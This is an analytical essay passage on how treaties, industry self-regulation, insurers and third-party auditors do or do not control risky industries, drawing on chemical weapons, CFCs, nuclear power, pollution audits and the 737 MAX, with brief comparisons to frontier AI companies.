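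### The export argument in 1997

The treaty was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had ratified it. At a hearing two weeks earlier, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joe Biden noted that American negotiators had insisted on the trade restrictions, which were meant for states that refused to join. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department warned that America's allies would now have to apply those restrictions to American companies.

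The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk, according to a White House fact sheet, FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The Congressional Record (1997) puts the industry's total exports at $60 billion, so the loss would have been

$600 million / $60 billion = 1%.

The association wanted the treaty ratified, so its estimate of a 1% direct loss may have been too high. In 1996 the chief executives of 53 of the companies also warned that the industry might lose its status as the world's preferred supplier, which could affect sales of chemicals that were not on any schedule.

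Opponents replied that large companies did not speak for the whole industry. Senator Jesse Helms said the association represented only 191 companies, but the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that big firms cope easily with regulation, which keeps smaller competitors out. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association's real motive might be to sell chemicals to countries like Iran. Frederick Webber, the association's president, denied wanting to weaken export controls and said a third of its members had sales below $100 million.

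The convention placed a light burden on small firms, though Rumsfeld had a point about regulation in general. The administration expected about 2,000 plants to file declarations, some 1,800 of them on a short form with boxes to tick. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), which called the regulatory burden costly, cited an official estimate of 2.9 to 9 hours of paperwork per chemical.

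The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The threat to exports gave industry a strong argument, but it was not the only reason for the result. The companies had supported a ban for almost twenty years, and the Senate had attached 28 conditions to reassure doubters.

Once the United States had joined, the threat of lost trade no longer gave it a reason to accept strict inspections. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* criticised Congress for trying to weaken the treaty's verification provisions soon after the treaty took effect. The implementing law of October 1998 let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Routine inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000.

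### The declared stockpiles and Syria's hidden one

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical munitions, which were the last stockpile declared by any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW (2023) puts the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. By then 193 states had joined the treaty, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside. This result is impressive, but it provides little evidence about resistance to commercial pressure, because governments owned the stockpiles and companies earned money by destroying them.

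Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened airstrikes. Trade had little to do with its decision. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities (OPCW, 2026), but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Government forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. At Douma in 2018 they used chlorine, which is so common in water treatment and industry that the convention's schedules do not list it. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that OPCW investigators have attributed to President Bashar al-Assad's forces.

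Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they found a large cache of undeclared weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that it included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). A UN official says in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have been involved in the programme.

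The Chemical Weapons Convention's ordinary layers failed from a common cause in Syria. The same government declared the country's chemical weapons, enforced the law against them and controlled the inspectors' access, so its decision to cheat disabled all three layers.

### Novichok and the war in Ukraine

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first made in the Soviet Union. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died the following July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent. Britain holds Russia responsible for both attacks, and Russia denies it.

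Novichok also showed that the treaty can ban a weapon without monitoring its ingredients. During the 1997 debate, Senator James Inhofe cited a press report that Russia had developed a chemical weapon from ingredients the treaty did not list. The general ban covered such a weapon, but companies did not have to declare the ingredients. Members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019. The United States changed its rules in January 2021, in the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021).

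Russian forces have since used toxic chemicals in Ukraine. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reports a Dutch intelligence finding that they dropped gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of trenches, and that they have used chloropicrin, a soil fumigant that can kill in enclosed spaces. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of Russia's use of riot control agents, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* notes that the OPCW's staff had confirmed the investigation's methodology. Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible next.

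Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, penalties for members that cheat are far less certain than penalties for states that never join. A peaceful country outside the treaty automatically loses its Schedule 2 trade with members, while a member that uses a nerve agent keeps that trade unless other governments decide to act. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after the Ghouta chemical attack, and restored them in 2026 under its new government. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023 because too few members voted for it, but it can still veto action by the UN Security Council.

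### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols and make plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but for the next decade it opposed new rules as premature.

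In 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFC production. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European producers faced weaker rules, and American companies feared another law that would bind only them. An international limit would apply to their rivals too. The protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

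In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont promised to phase out production completely. DuPont could afford to do this because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was already developing substitutes. The protocol would also help DuPont sell the substitutes, since limits on supply would raise the price of CFCs. The new evidence and the commercial opportunity arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

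The protocol protected that market from outsiders. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also listed products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and agreed to ban imports of these from non-members. Brack found that the negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of these trade bans. Some had wanted to maximise membership, while others had mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries without limits on CFCs.

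The text of the Montreal Protocol, published by UNEP, exempts a non-member from penalties if it meets the limits and reports its data. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption, so it penalises even countries without chemical weapons for staying outside.

Money also helped bring countries in. In 1990 members set up a fund to cover developing countries' switching costs, and China and India joined the protocol over the next two years. South Korea, which exported many of the products at risk, joined in 1992. Every country now belongs to the protocol, so the original trade ban no longer applies to anyone.

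### Illicit CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, which pointed to new, illegal production. A second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Meanwhile, investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives.

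China inspected manufacturers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly the level before the increase.

This cheating was unusually easy to expose because CFC-11 spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect it without permission to enter a factory. Even so, they took about five years to be sure. The Chinese government also had a good reason to act, because the cheating embarrassed the state while the profits went to small firms. Russia and Syria had no similar reason to stop chemical attacks by their own forces.

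### When a trade penalty works

A trade penalty is only as strong as the market inside the treaty. Suppose that a country could earn 100 from exports of a controlled product, and that joining the treaty would cost it 20. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If members make up a share m of the world market, joining pays when

100m − 20 > 100(1 − m), which simplifies to m > 0.6.

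If 40% of the market is inside the treaty, the country earns 20 by joining and 60 by staying out. At 90%, it earns 70 by joining and 10 by staying out. Without the trade rule, it would earn 80 as a member and 100 as an outsider, however many others had joined. The rule therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, in which joining is the better choice once enough others have joined.

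The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications but set no minimum share of the market. The United States had about a third of the world's chemical production capacity in 1993, so its absence would have weakened the penalty for other countries that stayed outside.

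Customs officers also have to recognise the goods. They can test a cylinder for CFCs or look up a refrigerator's coolant, but a circuit board cleaned with CFCs contains no trace of them. According to UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, the protocol's members considered restricting such products but decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Chlorine is easy to identify, but a ban on trading it would disrupt water treatment and much of industry.

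Substitutes make it easier for companies to accept a ban. DuPont could sell new refrigerants to the customers who had bought its CFCs. The protocol was more lenient where substitutes were lacking, as with the halon gases used to put out fires in submarines and aircraft.

Trade penalties matter least when a government sees military value in the banned product. CFCs offered no strategic advantage that could outweigh lost exports. Israel has a large chemical industry with a lot to gain from free trade, yet it has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1993. Egypt links its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons, and access to foreign markets for Schedule 2 chemicals is unlikely to persuade it.

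## Industry self-policing: chemical plants and nuclear power stations

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which lobbied the US Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, also tried to police its members' safety and pollution. It started a programme called Responsible Care after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. American nuclear utilities had created a similar programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Both industries feared that one careless company would ruin the rest, but the utilities gave their programme far more power over its members.

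### Responsible Care and free-riding

Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the industry's trade association responded in 1989 by making Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for poor compliance.

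Companies that share a reputation have an incentive to free-ride, enjoying the benefit while others pay for it. Suppose a cleaner plant costs its owner $1 million and brings the industry $5 million in benefits from a better reputation. If 100 equal companies share the benefit, the owner gets back only $50,000. A company with a quarter of the industry's sales would get back $1.25 million, so it might act even if nobody else did. King and Lenox expected large companies like DuPont to join for this reason. Jennifer Nash points out that smaller companies can enjoy benefits such as the association's lobbying without joining.

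*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two further problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when the worst polluters have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Moral hazard occurs when a member adopts the codes on paper but skips the expensive work, knowing that outsiders can't tell.

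### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, a register to which American factories must report their emissions. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme's members, 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with the rest of the industry.

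To compare different chemicals, King and Lenox divided the pounds released by the size of accidental spill that a plant must report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year, and calculated

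relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions.

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members, which fits adverse selection. But King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The results are better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed it down.

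The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members began cutting faster after 1990 while members continued at the same pace, possibly because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

### Later studies and outside certification

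The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, using data from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a separate study they found that membership made industrial accidents substantially less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and is hard to hide, so a member gains directly from advice on how to prevent one.

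The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to overhaul the programme in the early 2000s. It responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members later had to get outside certification of the management system as well. King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

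Certification makes it harder for a company to adopt the rules only on paper, but auditors mainly check that it has procedures and follows them, which it can do without polluting less. Another problem is that the company chooses and pays the auditor.

*Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), assessed Responsible Care more favorably. It noted that the council can expel members, and cited research that gives more credit to executives who press lagging companies at industry meetings. The pollution data suggest that this pressure achieved little in the 1990s, when no outsider was checking which companies lagged.

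### How INPO grades a plant

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. Officials recalled that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

The oil spill commission described how INPO inspections worked in about 2010. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, then two weeks at the plant, where it watched the staff at work and tested operators in a simulator. After another week or two of review, INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO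 inspected every plant once every two years.

INPO gave the detailed results only to the utility's chief executive and site managers. Once a year, though, its president gathered all the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

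Poor grades also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, looks at INPO's assessments and charges better plants less. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its cover. INPO can also suspend a member, but had never done so by 2007, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a utility or close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO learns of a reportable violation, it must make sure the NRC hears of it.

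Nuclear plants performed much better after INPO was created. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

INPO now monitors performance data continuously and, for some visits, sends smaller teams to plants that perform well, according to the NRC's latest report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. This saves effort, but it could make INPO slower to notice trouble at a plant with a good reputation.

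### Peach Bottom

INPO's own chronology suggests that it played a more modest role in the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania than most accounts give it. They treat the shutdown as the moment when INPO proved its power, and the oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns about the plant prompted the NRC to close it. The chronology appears in a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), an executive there, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

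INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. It gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade, a year later and a 4 in October 1986. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. The NRC also criticised the management, and its chairman met the chief executive too, but none of these efforts fixed the problem.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after engineers reported that operators were sleeping on duty. The company had hired the engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They had told management first and went to the NRC when nothing changed. INPO had warned about poor supervision for more than two years, but Pate's chronology does not mention sleeping operators until the shutdown.

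INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators, while Pate and a panel of executives from other utilities insisted that head office was at fault. In January 1988 Pate told the board that moving the same managers into new posts would not work. He also asked the company to share his letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for 27 months, and it worked only when the company needed the regulator's permission to restart the plant.

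### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away more than 15 cm of steel. Only a steel lining less than 1 cm thick still held back the high-pressure water.

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several signs. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC booklet, lists filters clogged with boric acid and corrosion particles, deposits on the air coolers and large amounts of acid on the lid. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the company, the industry and the NRC had failed to learn from earlier leaks. INPO's regular evaluations had not exposed the corrosion either. Many engineers believed that boric acid would dry out on a hot lid and do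 little harm, so a second inspector with the same training was likely to make the same mistake.

Cost also affected more than one layer. In August 2001 the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that they had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. In a report leaked to the New York Times and described by Ideastream Public Media (2002), INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem.

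Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and only in 2009 was the NRC satisfied that FirstEnergy had corrected the organisational problems behind the damage.

### Safety culture as a layer

After Davis-Besse, INPO published principles for a strong safety culture, meaning values and behaviour that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority". Such a culture could matter most where inspectors are absent, since an operator may notice a leak months before anyone else. But a plant's safety culture is not very independent of its management. At Peach Bottom, internal investigators heard that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time. One shift threw a quality inspector out of the control room and laughed about it. The NRC finally learned of the problems from outsiders.

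Culture is also hard to measure. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but over the same period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The oil spill commission blamed a focus on workers' everyday accidents over rarer, larger hazards. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, reviewers judged its safety management fairly strong, although 46% of the crew they surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger.

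The US Navy has tried to make good habits less dependent on individuals. From 1915 to 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a system in which managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. Another office enforces the rules. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. An AI company could divide authority the same way, but its chief executive would also be responsible for sales and might overrule the safety office.

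### Why INPO was stronger, and whether AI companies could copy it

Common explanations for INPO's relative success are that utilities shared the consequences of any accident, faced real penalties, and mostly did not compete for customers.

| | Chemical makers, 1990s | Nuclear utilities, 1980s | Frontier AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong, through the industry's reputation | Strong, through public opposition and new rules | Partial, since rivals may win the customers of a company at fault |
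| Penalties behind the programme | Expulsion, never used | Shutdown by the NRC, dearer insurance | No US regulator with powers like the NRC's |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak, with mostly local monopolies | Intense |

Shared fate helps to explain why an industry sets up a programme, but chemical companies also had it and their programme was weak. New reactor companies are now another test. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. INPO has been trying to recruit newcomers, partly by arguing that safety and reliability helped existing utilities to grow (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026).

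The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair cites the industry's strong safety culture as the reason. If newcomers stay outside INPO as the NRC cuts its inspections, two layers of containment, industry self-policing and federal inspection, will weaken at the same time.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The Peach Bottom case supports this, as does an experiment in finance. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

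Weak competition probably made INPO easier to start. A utility with a local monopoly could usually recover approved safety costs from its customers, and it lost little by showing a neighbour how it ran a plant. Some utilities now compete and still share safety information through INPO, so an established programme evidently does not depend on monopolies. It also helps that reliable operation saves utilities money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But at Davis-Besse the safe choice was to stop the plant and inspect it, so the financial incentive was to keep it running.

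The offshore oil industry resembles AI more closely, because its companies compete and guard their technology. The oil spill commission recommended an equivalent of INPO, but an official warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential designs. The commission also wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but the industry placed its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute.

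AI companies partly share a common fate, but for the most part they face strong competition and no strong penalties. There are few of them, though, which limits free-riding. INPO's use of peer inspectors would be hard to copy, because an inspector from a rival laboratory could learn research methods worth billions of dollars. Evaluators with no model to sell would be safer.

### Insurance as a control

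*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could supply some of the missing discipline. Insurance can make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this, for example by inspecting the company, setting conditions and charging more for greater risk. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

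Trout sees a large potential benefit for frontier AI, partly because an AI company could cause more damage than it could ever pay for. Suppose that a precaution costing $500 million would remove a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected saving to society is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion,

so the precaution is worth taking. But if the company has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected saving is 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. An insurer liable for the full $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 billion to cover the risk, which would make the precaution worthwhile. The company has little reason to buy such expensive cover, however, unless the law requires it.

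Trout therefore proposes that the law require AI developers to carry insurance, but only for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL, would cover the few large developers, and a developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but a single insurer would at least have no need to compete for customers by offering lax conditions.

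Nuclear insurance is an imperfect precedent for AI. NEIL mainly covers damage to the utilities' own plants and the cost of interrupted power, and federal law limits what utilities owe the public after an accident. A reactor owner has a multibillion-dollar plant to protect, but the victims of an AI disaster might all be outsiders, so an AI insurer would have a strong reason to prevent such harm only if courts or legislators made developers pay for it. The insurer would also need reliable information about the risk. NEIL can consult INPO's inspectors, who have studied similar reactors for decades, while an AI insurer would have to judge new models every few months.

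## Inspectors paid or employed by the firm they inspect

Chemical companies that belong to Responsible Care choose and pay the auditors who certify their management systems. Firms in many other industries do the same, and American aircraft makers even employ some of the people who check their designs for the government. A third-party audit adds little protection if the auditor would lose too much business by reporting bad news. In India, four economists tested the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

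### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, though the rules included safeguards. A plant that filed no report risked closure, an auditor who filed false ones could lose their licence, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

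*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

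With the regulator's help, the economists randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and changed the system for them. The other 240 stayed under the usual rules. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual practice | Changed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
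| Payment | The plant paid whatever it had agreed with the auditor | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks |

In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed the same:

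0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees.

An auditor with ten of these plants would have lost 175,000 rupees by dropping from the top group to the bottom, which made false reports much more expensive to buy.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors had apparently made up readings low enough to satisfy the regulator but high enough to be believable.

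Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less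 than three percentage points, which could be chance.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions that followed honest reports, apparently because they were the most likely to face a serious penalty. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above the limit.

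The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the treated group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because without back-checks a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side, and back-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. The results cover only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start to collude with the auditors.

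Gujarat adopted a version of the reform statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and each plant still pays for its audit but at a fixed price. Plants can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

Gujarat's auditors had competed for clients, and such competition can make inspections more lenient, because customers may see leniency as better service. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. They hoped to earn more from later repairs and servicing, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year.

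For each facility, Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. This is a larger effect than it sounds, because only 7% of cars failed:

0.07 / 7 = 0.01,

so each extra rival let through about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.09 points, after they allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

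Drivers choose their own garages, but two comparisons make it unlikely that districts with many garages simply had better-maintained cars. At 442 facilities that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, nearby rivals did not raise the pass rate. Competition also had a stronger effect on cars whose tests were easier to manipulate. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before a test, and the rules for cars built before 2001 made this harder to detect.

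New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. They had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory discount. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, openly or undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences, equal to about 1.5% of the garages in the study. For most garages, the risk of losing a licence was evidently too small to outweigh the risk of losing customers.

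### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

A company that issues bonds usually pays the agencies that rate them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business, but their competitor Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. They measured Fitch's share from 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006, then looked at how Moody's and S&P rated companies in each industry.

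Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies gave more generous ratings. A difference of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after controlling for each company's finances. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

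Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a strong reason to stay accurate, and that reason weakens if it may lose the business anyway. If they are right, adding more auditors may not improve audits.

Later research is less clear. Bae, Kang and Wang's *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P became more generous after Fitch gained market share but stricter after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

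The New York evidence is stronger, partly because a driver can easily go to another garage. By contrast, Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot escape a bad rating by going elsewhere. Competition also seems to do less harm when the users of a report pay for it. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly.

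### Boeing's race with Airbus

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the inspectors are the firm's own employees. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. About six weeks later Boeing's board approved the MAX, which would put larger engines on the existing 737. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the original 737 in 1967.

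Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the new model without expensive simulator training. Boeing made this a design goal and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to keep the differences between the models small, or to make them look small.

The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, a difference that was hard to avoid and that tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down automatically. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because describing it as new might lead to more certification work and training.

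### Certification by Boeing's own employees

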